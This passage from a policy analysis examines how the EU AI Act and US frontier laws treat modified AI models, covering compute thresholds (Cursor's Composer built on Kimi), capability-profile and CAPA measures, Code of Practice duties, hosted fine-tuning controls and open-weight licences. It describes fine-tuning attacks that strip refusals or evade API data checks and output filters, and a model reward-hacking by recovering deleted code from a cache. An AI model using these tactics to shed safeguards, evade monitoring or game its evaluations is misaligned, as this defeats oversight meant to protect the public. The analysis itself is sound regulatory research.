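Cursor doesn't explain how it measured compute, and some of that compute may not count. As an earlier section explained, it is unclear whether someone modifying an ordinary model must include the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if almost 90% of the compute Cursor added were excluded, and Composer 2.5 only if about 94% were. Both models are therefore above the threshold unless Cursor's figures are wildly wrong.

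Cursor could also argue that it fine-tuned Kimi through an API, since Moonshot says that Cursor accesses Kimi through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. But the *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor ran the training itself and sent Fireworks the updated weights after every step, so that Fireworks could run the model on practice tasks. Cursor therefore controlled the weights, and the Commission treats that control as an important factor.

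The other argument, that Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, is weak. The Commission exempts large models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. Composer plans projects, searches the web, answers questions and writes software in many languages, and the Commission counts code as text. So if Cursor offers Composer in the EU, as it presumably does, Cursor is very likely the provider of a general-purpose model.

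It may well be the provider of a systemic-risk model too. Moonshot has said that it trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then K2.5 on about 15 trillion more, with 32 billion weights active on each token. The usual formula gives

6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

for the base model, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Cursor's shares then imply a total of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.9 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Both are above 10^25, and would be even if one counted only half of Moonshot's training tokens. The estimate is rough, but it describes a real case of a model that passes the threshold in somebody else's hands. Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that Composer is well behind the most advanced models. Its report calls Composer 2 a "frontier-level coding model", which wouldn't help.

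Under the American laws, the same product brings no duties, because Composer 2.5 is below 10^26 FLOP even when Moonshot's compute is added to Cursor's. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it either. Cursor's own training probably exceeded the bill's fine-tuning threshold, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and Kimi K2.5 was too small to be one.

Cursor is also a good example of the kind of firm that can cross the EU line, one that can afford to stop modifying other companies' models. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much compute, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. On the estimate above, that is roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to count as a frontier model under California law. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had finished buying the company,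 and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported at the end of November that the programming tool was now called Grok Build.

The one-third rule gives a sensible answer here, because Composer 2 differs substantially from its base model. In Cursor's tests, scores rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on the company's own benchmark of programming tasks and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark.

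On another public benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the measured gain from Cursor's training depends on whose score for the original model is used. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7 for Composer 2. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, and by that figure Cursor's training would have added less than a point. The two scores for Kimi K2.5 presumably differ because the companies ran it with different surrounding software. A regulator that wanted to measure change directly would often run into such disputes.

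### Comparing capability profiles

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues work out what measuring the change directly would involve. They consider borrowing the Act's test for high-risk systems, but that test depends partly on whether the system's intended purpose has changed, and a general-purpose model has no intended purpose.

Their preferred method is to compare capability profiles. An evaluator gives both versions of the model tasks of graded difficulty and works out how hard a task each version can handle in four broad cognitive domains. This produces four numbers per version. The distance between the versions is the sum of the differences, ignoring signs:

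d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

where the o's are the levels of the original model and the a's those of the altered one.

Suppose the original model scores 4.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 2.5. One firm raises the first score to 4.4, and another firm then raises the second to 3.5. The modifications have distances of 0.4 and 0.5, so the final model is 0.9 away from the original. If the limit were 0.8, each firm would stay below it, but comparing the final model with the original would show that together they had made a new model. The compute rule has no equivalent comparison, so this would help with the successive modifiers discussed in the earlier section. However, the distances add up only if the changes don't cancel out, and the law would still have to specify which firm becomes the provider.

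An evaluator could instead take the largest single difference, which is 0.5 in the example. That would be better for noticing a jump in one ability but worse for tracking a series of small changes, so the study favours the sum.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have the same profile and still answer many individual questions differently. To detect this, the study suggests a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, which Goel, Struber and colleagues introduced in *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight* (2025). Both models answer the same multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator records the probability each model assigns to each option. Then

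CAPA = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, and A is the average over all questions. E is the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models that are right equally often:

E = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × 1 ÷ (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options per question. The first product is the chance that both are right. The rest is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models, and negative values mean the models disagree more than expected by chance.

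Take ten questions with four options each, and treat each model as certain of its answers. The original and the modified model both get eight right. They are both right on seven questions, each is right on one that the other gets wrong, and on the last they give the same wrong answer. They agree on eight of the ten questions, so A = 0.8. E is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653, and

CAPA = (0.8 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

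The models have the same test score, but their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect. If they had given different wrong answers to the last question, CAPA would have fallen to 0.13.

The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can give a low score even when a model hasn't changed, so a regulator would have to use it carefully. Suppose a model gives the correct option 70% on every question and each of the other three 10%. When this model is compared with itself, A and E are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. CAPA can only reach 1 if both models are certain of every answer. A fair test would therefore score the modified model against the original and compare the result with the original's score against itself, instead of with 1.

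The study gives two reasons for preferring capability profiles: general-purpose models are defined by the breadth of what they can do, and CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. Capability profiles fit two parts of the Commission's legal standard, generality and capabilities, much better than the third, systemic risk. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests could have the same four numbers in its profile as before. CAPA might detect more of this change if the questions were carefully chosen, but multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to testing whether a model refuses.

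Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding a profile of propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), but they leave this for future work. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 shows why such a profile would be useful. Cursor deleted features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them. The model sometimes found a workaround, in one case by recovering a deleted piece of the program from a leftover cache file. A capability test would count this as skill, but a customer might also want to know that the model tends to do it.

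### Proxies, and why the study sets no threshold

The study estimates that testing every modified model would be moderately burdensome, so it also looks at proxies that are easier to measure. These include compute, the cost of the modification, the amount and variety of the data, and the strength of the change, such as how far the weights moved. Each can be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model. For quantization, which rounds the weights, only the strength of the change is useful, because the technique takes hardly any money, compute or data.

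The study proposes experiments to find which proxies work. A regulator would choose one technique, say quantization, and apply it to several models at several strengths, such as 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight. It would measure each model's capability profile before and after each change, and check whether the number of bits predicts how much the profile changes. If it does, the regulator can decide how large a change in the profile matters and find the corresponding number of bits. It would then repeat the experiment for other popular techniques, such as fine-tuning with adapters.

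The study describes this protocol but does not carry it out. It also predicts that the relationship between a proxy and the change in behaviour will differ between techniques, even between different ways of fine-tuning, which is a problem for any rule with a single compute figure. The European Commission published a rule of this kind in the same year. The Commission expects that using a third of the original compute will change a model significantly, and this is very likely right, as Composer shows. The protocol would have tested whether much smaller amounts also do so.

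The study sets no threshold of its own for profiles, CAPA or any proxy. According to the study, there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, so the choice is a matter of policy and law. The study also lacked the data to show how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. The methods are therefore still some way from being usable, because a modifier who learns that its model has moved by 0.9 can't tell whether that makes it a provider.

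### Adding a scan for new or amplified risks

Hacker and Holweg instead ask what harm a modification could do. Their hybrid test supplements the compute threshold with what they call consequence scanning, in which the modifier checks whether its changes introduce new risks or amplify existing ones.

They recommend structuring the risk analysis with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method engineers have long used. The modifier lists the ways the model could fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. In one of their examples, a model tuned with human feedback, similar to the assistants lawyers use, gives harmful advice to someone who is suicidal because its training never covered psychological warning signs. The tuning would take very little compute, but someone who asked what happens when a distressed person uses the product would have a good chance of spotting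 the danger.

In another of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on documents that include several news reports about misconduct at one organisation, and the model later accuses an innocent law professor there. Few people would predict this from reading the data. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. A scan done only on paper before training would therefore miss a lot, so the modifier would also have to test the finished model.

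The bigger difficulty is deciding how much new risk should make a modifier a model provider. Almost any useful specialisation creates some. In the hospital example, the French supplier's model answers hospital staff's questions about drugs, which the original wasn't built to do, and a wrong answer could hurt a patient. If that is enough, most firms that fine-tune models for medicine, law or finance will become model providers, with duties designed for much larger companies. If only severe, large-scale risks count, the supplier avoids those duties, but the anonymous user who removed the refusals might not. Limiting the scan to such risks would also fit the Act's concept of systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg want duties to grow with both the extent of the modification and the likely harm, so crossing the threshold would have less effect.

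### Cost, predictability and gaming

| Test | Cost | Can a modifier predict the result? | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Almost nothing | Yes, before training | Divide the training between firms, or choose a method that needs less compute |
| Capability profiles | Broad testing of both versions | Only roughly | Train the model on the test questions, or make it underperform |
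| CAPA | A set of multiple-choice questions for both versions | Hardly | Influence the choice of questions |
| Validated proxies | Low for modifiers, high for whoever runs the experiments | Yes, for techniques that researchers have studied | Switch to a technique that nobody has studied |
| Compute plus risk scan | A short review, plus tests if it finds something | Only for clear cases | Write an optimistic review |

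Compute looks better in this table than its critics suggest. Gaming the threshold is also less of a problem than it might seem, because modifiers already want to use as little compute as possible and ordinary fine-tuning never gets near the threshold.

The people who would have to measure a model's change directly are also the people best able to manipulate the result. A modifier that doesn't want to become a provider has a reason to show that its model has barely changed, and it controls the model. Even without bad intentions, test questions end up in training data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives this as one reason Cursor built its own benchmark, and says that OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known coding test after finding that leading models could reproduce the solutions from memory. An independent evaluator with secret questions could avoid most of these problems, but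 testing hundreds of thousands of modified models this way would be expensive.

The risk scan addresses risk directly, which the compute threshold does not, but its result is harder to predict. Two careful firms could scan the same modification and reach different conclusions, and neither would know which was right until the AI Office or a court reviewed it. In its FAQ, the European Commission promises modifiers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, and an open-ended scan would make that promise hard to keep.

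The most workable approach is probably to combine a compute threshold with a short published list of changes. A firm that adds more than a third of the original compute, as Cursor did, would automatically count as a provider. Below that threshold, a modifier would become a provider only if it had made a change on the list, such as removing safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The list would be narrower than Hacker and Holweg's scan and would miss dangers that nobody had thought of, but a small firm could read it in five minutes. This approach would do little about the anonymous user in the hospital example, who is unlikely to read the list, fill in a scan or answer letters from the AI Office.

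## What original developers must do about later modifications

Almost all modifiers stay below the EU threshold, and the American frontier laws impose hardly any duties for models that someone else has modified. The original developer is therefore usually the only company with frontier duties, and the question is how far those duties extend to other people's changes.

The European Commission says that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a modification above the one-third line will change systemic risk, so the provider presumably has to consider smaller ones. This doesn't strictly follow, since the Commission might think that nobody can foresee the effects of smaller ones either. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm, and a developer can reasonably foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals. The developer doesn't have to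 predict every modification. The American company in the hospital example could not have known about the French supplier's discharge letters, but it could have expected people to fine-tune its model on medical text.

Orrick also reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible when a modification falls below the threshold, but sees an exception if the modifier markets the modified model under its own name. Modifiers routinely do this, so the exception would apply to most modifications below the threshold, and the Commission's promise that most modifiers will not become providers would mean very little.

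### What the Code of Practice requires

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's general duties into specific measures for providers of systemic-risk models. Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. Several of the chapter's measures deal with modification, though it has no separate commitment on the subject.

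#### Testing and the safety margin

The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of systemic risk. When a signatory tests a model, it must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this. A signatory must also check whether its safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks, and the more its case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the check must be. It therefore can't just report that the released version refuses dangerous requests.

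How demanding the testing is depends on whose modifications the developer tests for. A test that matches the resources of a hobbyist with one rented chip costs much less than one that matches those of a well-funded laboratory. The developer writes the risk scenarios itself, but it has to explain them to the AI Office.

The developer must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the model's abilities later improve or people get around its safeguards. The Code gives no figure for the margin, but Davidson and colleagues' findings on cheap enhancements suggest it should be wide. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess, and where necessary tighten the licence, withhold the model or recall it.

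#### Safeguards

Developers must make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model. Refusal training combined with filters may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but refusal training may give almost no protection in a model people can download. The Code's examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users at first and delaying the release of the weights.

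Researchers have not yet found a safeguard inside the weights that reliably survives later modification. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The document also cites a study in which filtering biohazard text out of the pre-training data made a model over ten times more resistant than methods applied after pre-training did. OpenAI tried a milder measure when it trained its open model gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets, and found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

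#### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, a signatory must keep gathering information about what its model can do and how people use it. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. The signatory must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which closely approximates what a modifier would have after removing the refusals.

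The developer has to update its report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The Code's examples include further training that changes the model's abilities, and are not limited to the developer's own training. If outsiders showed that training on 1,000 examples could greatly improve the model, as with the Qwen model in the previous section, the developer would probably have to reassess it despite having changed nothing.

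Signatories must also tell modifiers and users where they can report serious incidents. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in one, it has 15 days to report serious harm to health and 10 days to report a death. The duty to report is broader than the duty to anticipate. One wrong painkiller dose is probably not a systemic risk, so the American company had no duty under the Code to test for it, even if it has to report the patient's case.

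#### Information for modifiers

The Code requires signatories to share very little with modifiers. In a recital, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers, possibly through agreements to share information, but no measure obliges them to give modifiers their test results. They have to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

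### Controls when the developer hosts the fine-tuning

In March 2025, four months before the Code was published, Williams and colleagues listed further duties that legislators could place on original developers. Markus Anderljung, a co-author, also helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. The Code now includes two of the listed duties, testing for risky modifications and leaving a buffer for them. The others depend much more on whether the developer keeps control of the weights.

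| Duty | What a host can achieve | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Warn customers which changes are likely to weaken safeguards | Customers who want to weaken them |
| Limit modifications | Reject training runs that are too large or use prohibited data | Harmful changes that need little data |
| Monitor | Inspect the training data and test the finished model | Data designed to look harmless |
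| Vet customers | Keep known abusers out and give trusted firms more freedom | Customers who lie, or whose accounts somebody steals |
| Withdraw access | Stop further use of a dangerous version | Harm already done, and answers already copied |

If the American company had kept its weights private and the French supplier had fine-tuned the model through an API, the company could have scanned the supplier's training data, checked that the finished version still refused dangerous requests, and filtered its answers once it was in use. The anonymous user would have had no weights to edit, and nobody could have started a chain of copies outside the company's control.

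Informing customers is the easiest of these controls and works best against accidents. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of both open and hosted models. Customers who know this can mix refusal examples into their own data or repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. The developer can also run those tests itself before it activates a customer's version.

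Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could, for example, block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute, or carry out extra checks before allowing it. No single run below that cap could cross the EU's one-third threshold, and the developer would have a clearer idea of which changes to test for. But the cap would allow about 10,000 times more compute than the French supplier needed. Training the model to stop refusing requests would also take too little compute to reach the cap. Restrictions on the fine-tuning data, such as a ban on material about biological weapons, are more useful.

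Those restrictions depend on monitoring, which skilled attackers can evade. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of the training data and the filters on inputs and outputs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a similar attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo to argue that restricting open weights does not address the more basic weakness of fine-tuning. The paper is right about the weakness but understates the advantage of hosting, because a host that discovers the attack can switch off the altered version and check other customers' versions for the same trick.

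Vetting becomes more important when a legitimate customer needs abilities that would be dangerous in other hands. In August 2026, OpenAI offered approved defenders a cybersecurity model with fewer restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the model responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, against 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. With a gap that large, most of the protection comes from choosing the right customers. OpenAI vetted these customers to use the model rather than fine-tune it, but a developer could use the same arrangement for both. OpenAI also lets firms such as Accenture and IBM build the models into products and services for their own clients, so it relies partly on those firms to choose suitable clients.

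Withdrawing access is the only one of these controls that still works after the others have failed. It can't undo an attack, recall a second model that the customer has already trained on the first model's answers, or stop a banned customer from moving to another developer. Williams and colleagues note that refusing customers because of past violations would require some kind of central register.

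If only developers have duties, the regulator also depends on them to catch dangerous modifications. If a developer misses one, the regulator may have no power to act against the modifier. The rules would have to cover corporate groups too, or a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the developer itself is not allowed to do.

### Worst-case tests before release

The best-documented attempt to test what a model could do after modification is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers had mostly measured how often the released version refused dangerous requests, even though a determined attacker would modify the model first. OpenAI therefore modified the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, removing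 its refusals and giving it extra training in biology or cybersecurity. It did not release these versions.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI has said the original training took about 2.1 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a third of that would cost $1.4 million, which is within the attacker's budget. A developer can evidently investigate some of the modifications that the Commission considers unforeseeable.

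Wallace and colleagues compared the hostile versions with o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are private, and in biology also with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" capability level in its safety framework. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Tests | Hostile gpt-oss against o3 | Hostile gpt-oss against open models |
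|---|---|---|
| Biology, run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Cybersecurity, run by OpenAI | Worse on every test that told the models apart | Not compared |

The model stopped refusing almost entirely and kept its general abilities, so the refusals offered no real protection against this attacker. OpenAI was reassured because the model, even without refusals, was not capable enough to be very dangerous. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Extra cybersecurity training barely helped, because the model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using tools.

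OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same hostile training. But its training sets were small and its tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at the added risk of each release. Even if every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, these small increases can add up to a very dangerous model. The Code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do, regardless of what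 else is available.

The reassuring result is also out of date. In July 2025, just before the release, OpenAI already treated one of its hosted models as High in biology, and the cybersecurity model it offered to defenders in August 2026 reached High in that field. Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that repeated the test on a leading open model today might well get a result that weighs against release.

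Few developers seem to have run such a test, or at least published one. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* named gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model, to its authors' knowledge, for which anyone had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. In November, the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI jointly recommended these tests as a necessary step before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers of open models should be more cautious in setting the capability levels that trigger further checks, because they can't rely on controls after release.

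There is no agreed standard for how much effort testers should put into tampering with a model. The Singapore document says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Until this is resolved, one developer could fine-tune its model for a weekend, another could spend millions, and both could claim to have matched the relevant misusers.

### Contracts between developer and modifier

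Since the Act leaves the relationship between developers and modifiers largely unregulated, the two sides have to settle most of it by contract. (The Code's commitment on "responsibility allocation" does not help. As DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, it covers who inside a provider is responsible for systemic risk.)

The modifier should first ask the original developer for the model's training compute, to avoid the EU's lower fallback limit. A developer that considers the figure a trade secret can disclose it in confidence.

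The developer needs notice before the modifier crosses the compute threshold, so that it knows when its own responsibility for that version ends. That date may be hard to determine because, as Orrick observes, the guidelines do not say whether one firm's successive modifications add up. Orrick advises firms to track them continuously. A firm that adds 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn may become a provider in autumn, even though neither run exceeded the threshold. A sensible contract would require the modifier to warn the developer when its runs together reach, say, a quarter of the original compute.

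A modifier that expects to become a provider should also negotiate for the developer's safety file. The Code allows lighter treatment of a risk if a new model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" that has already gone through the full assessment. To use another developer's model as the reference, a company needs the weights and all the information a full assessment would require. It must also show that the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. A firm that retrained a model on software might meet these conditions for biological risks but not for cyberattacks. Without the file, it would have to do the full assessment for both.

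A developer can use its usage terms to ban a modifier from using certain training data, require tests before release and make the modifier pass the same terms on to its own customers. Besides the reporting and audit rights mentioned earlier, Orrick recommends making the modifier pay for updates to the developer's regulatory documents. These clauses give the developer grounds to cut off a customer and some of the information needed for monitoring. They are much harder to enforce against strangers who have downloaded public weights.

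Orrick suggests that modifiers indemnify the developer, meaning they promise to reimburse it for fines that result from their breach of contract. This shifts the cost of a fine but not the developer's duties, because the Act places those on whoever meets its definition of a provider. The AI Office is not a party to the contract, so it can still demand documents from the developer, order it to reduce a risk and fine it. The developer can then try to recover the money from the modifier, but it will not recover much of a €15 million fine from a start-up with €2 million in assets.

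The indemnity may not apply if the AI Office fines a developer because its risk assessment ignored fine-tuning, since the failure would be the developer's own and the modifier might have kept every promise in the contract. Some courts may also refuse to enforce a promise to pay somebody else's regulatory fine. A clause declaring that the modifier "becomes the provider" can show what the two companies intended, but the Commission will apply the legal test to what they actually did.

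### The objection that developers will become too restrictive

If a developer is responsible for other people's changes to its model, its easiest protection is to forbid them. Williams and colleagues consider this a serious danger. If developers ban useful modifications along with harmful ones, small firms lose the chance to build specialised products, and the few companies that train frontier models gain even more power. Monitoring could also deter customers. A developer might feel obliged to store their conversations for long periods to prove that it was watching, and a hospital could reasonably refuse to use a model on those terms.

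A legal duty is unlikely to make developers shut out customers who do ordinary fine-tuning, because developers earn money from those customers, who can go elsewhere if one developer is too strict. Many developers already claim to monitor use, limit fine-tuning and forbid attempts to remove safeguards, so the duty would largely make existing practice universal. It can also be narrow. Williams and colleagues propose that developers identify the modifications likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and guard against those where feasible, with guidance from the authorities. Such a rule would have little effect on a hospital supplier training a model on discharge letters.

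The replies are weaker for customers in sensitive fields. A vaccine laboratory and a would-be bioterrorist may want to train a model on some of the same papers. The developer earns little from the laboratory but faces a large penalty if it mistakenly serves the terrorist, so it will be tempted to refuse both. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues encourage methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but they acknowledge that these methods take more effort. Vetted access is probably the best compromise, though it favours large, established institutions that can prove who they are. A regulator could make refusal less attractive by accepting careful vetting as evidence that the developer had done its duty, even if a vetted customer later misused the model.

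## How publishing the weights shifts duties

Vetting customers only works while the developer decides who gets the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model. The developer's legal duties mostly stay the same, but it can no longer perform several of them.

### What the developer can no longer do

Suppose that a month after release, the American company in the hospital example discovers that its model often gets painkiller doses wrong for people with kidney disease. If it hosted the model, it could search its logs for similar questions, add a filter the same afternoon and give every customer a corrected version a few weeks later.

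A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people ask downloaded copies of it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page for its Llama models says Meta has no access to the prompts or answers unless users send them to Meta or publish them.

The company can upload a corrected version, but everyone who has the old one decides whether to switch. The French supplier would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result again. The start-up, which got its copy from the anonymous user, may never hear of the correction. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but most people want security patches, whereas someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals doesn't want a version that restores them.

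Withdrawing the model is just as hard. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and by 4 August an apparent third-party copy was online. If Moonshot deleted its own page, the other copies would still work.

The size of the largest models gives some protection against misuse. Willison (2026) puts K3's files at 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people will therefore rent K3 from a cloud company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. But a well-funded attacker can get 20 chips, and most published models are far smaller.

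| Duty | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Still possible, but the developer has no second chance |
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Still possible |
| Protecting the weights against theft | Pointless for the published version |
| Reporting incidents | Possible only if somebody tells the developer |
| Monitoring use | Impossible for downloaded copies, though the developer can watch forums and model hubs |
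| Correcting the model | The developer can offer a new version but can't install it |
| Recalling the model | The developer can stop new downloads only from pages it controls |

Legislators have recognised some of these limits. The shutdown duty in the final version of SB 1047 covered only models the developer controlled, and the EU's Code of Practice stops requiring security measures for a model once its weights are public. But the AI Act lets the Commission order a recall. A developer that deleted its own page and asked hosts to delete their copies would probably have done all a regulator could demand.

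Regulators can also struggle to hold modifiers to account. The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world, so a Brazilian firm that retrained a model past the one-third threshold and offered it in the EU would owe the same duties as a French one, but collecting a fine from the Brazilian firm would be much harder. Finding the anonymous user in the hospital example wouldn't help the AI Office, because that person probably has no duties under the model rules.

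### The EU exemption for open-source models

The AI Act relaxes some duties for developers who publish their models openly. According to the European Commission, they don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and those from outside the EU don't need an authorised representative. The Commission reasons that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights and architecture already gives outsiders much of the transparency the documentation is meant to provide.

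Publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright owners' opt-outs. Providers of open models therefore still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

The transparency argument doesn't explain why a foreign developer needs no representative. Publishing the weights doesn't give the AI Office a contact in the EU, which it may need more when the developer has no European customers or contracts.

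The exemption does not apply at all to systemic-risk models. Their providers owe all the ordinary duties as well as the systemic-risk ones, however free the licence is.

#### Licences that qualify and licences that don't

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations and how to build it into a product. An exempt developer must therefore still publish part of what the documentation duty would have required.

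The Commission gives examples of terms that are compatible with the exemption and terms that aren't.

| Subject | Compatible | Not compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Proportionate bans on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights | Research or non-commercial use only |
| Redistribution | Crediting the developer, or keeping the same licence for modified versions | A ban on passing the model on |
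| Large users | No extra licence | A separate licence above a certain number of monthly users |
| Access | Identity checks that don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country | Access only through a site that charges users or shows them paid advertisements |
| Support | Optional paid services | Support that users must buy |
| Personal data | Processing solely for the model's security | Collecting data for other purposes |

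Transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of firm in EU law, don't count as monetisation.

Moonshot's licences show how easily a model can lose the exemption. Kimi K2 has a standard free licence with one added condition, that very large commercial users display the model's name. This resembles ordinary attribution, so the licence probably qualifies. K3's licence also requires a separate agreement with Moonshot for any company that sells access to models as a service and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. The Commission lists separate commercial licences for specific uses among the terms that disqualify a model, so K3 very likely fails. Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, also fail because Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in them to people living in the EU or companies based there.

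K3 probably couldn't use the exemption under any licence. Moonshot doesn't seem to have published the model's training compute, but a rough estimate is possible. If K3 saw as many tokens as Kimi K2.5 did, about 30.5 trillion, the number of weights that must work on each token to reach the systemic-risk threshold is

10^25 ÷ (6 × 30.5 trillion) ≈ 55 billion

That is 2% of K3's 2.8 trillion weights. In K2.5 the share was about 3%, so K3 is probably above the threshold. Even if it were below, the Commission could still designate it because of its capabilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes an EU official who made this point in 2025 about DeepSeek, which had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

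#### What someone who modifies an exempt model owes

A modifier who stays below the one-third threshold has no model duties, regardless of the original model's licence. A modifier who exceeds it becomes the provider of a new version, and whether that version is exempt should depend on how the modifier releases it.

Suppose the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example is open and exempt, and a firm trains it on 6 trillion more tokens. If the firm publishes the result under a free licence, it owes a copyright policy and a training summary, both limited to its own 6 trillion tokens. If it keeps the weights and sells access to the result, it must also document the modification for the authorities and its customers, and appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU. The European Commission says that a free licence should let people release their modified versions on closed terms.

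Cursor did roughly this when it turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer. It sells Composer as a service, so it can't claim the exemption, and Composer 2 is probably above the systemic-risk threshold anyway.

Like someone who modifies an older model, the firm with a closed version may have no original documentation to add to. It can start from the architecture and usage information that the original developer had to publish, but will have to find out the rest by testing.

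### When the original developer excludes the EU

A developer that uploads a model to a public hub accessible in the EU has placed it on the EU market. The developer is then the model's provider, wherever it is based. The same applies if the developer supplies the model only to a firm outside the EU, which then sells a product containing it in the EU.

Under the European Commission's rule, a developer can avoid a provider's duties only by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU. Whoever builds the model into a system sold there then becomes the model's provider. The exclusion must cover both distribution and use, including integration into products meant for the EU. The Commission wants every model in use in the EU to comply with the Act, and this rule means it can always hold someone responsible.

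#### Tencent's licence

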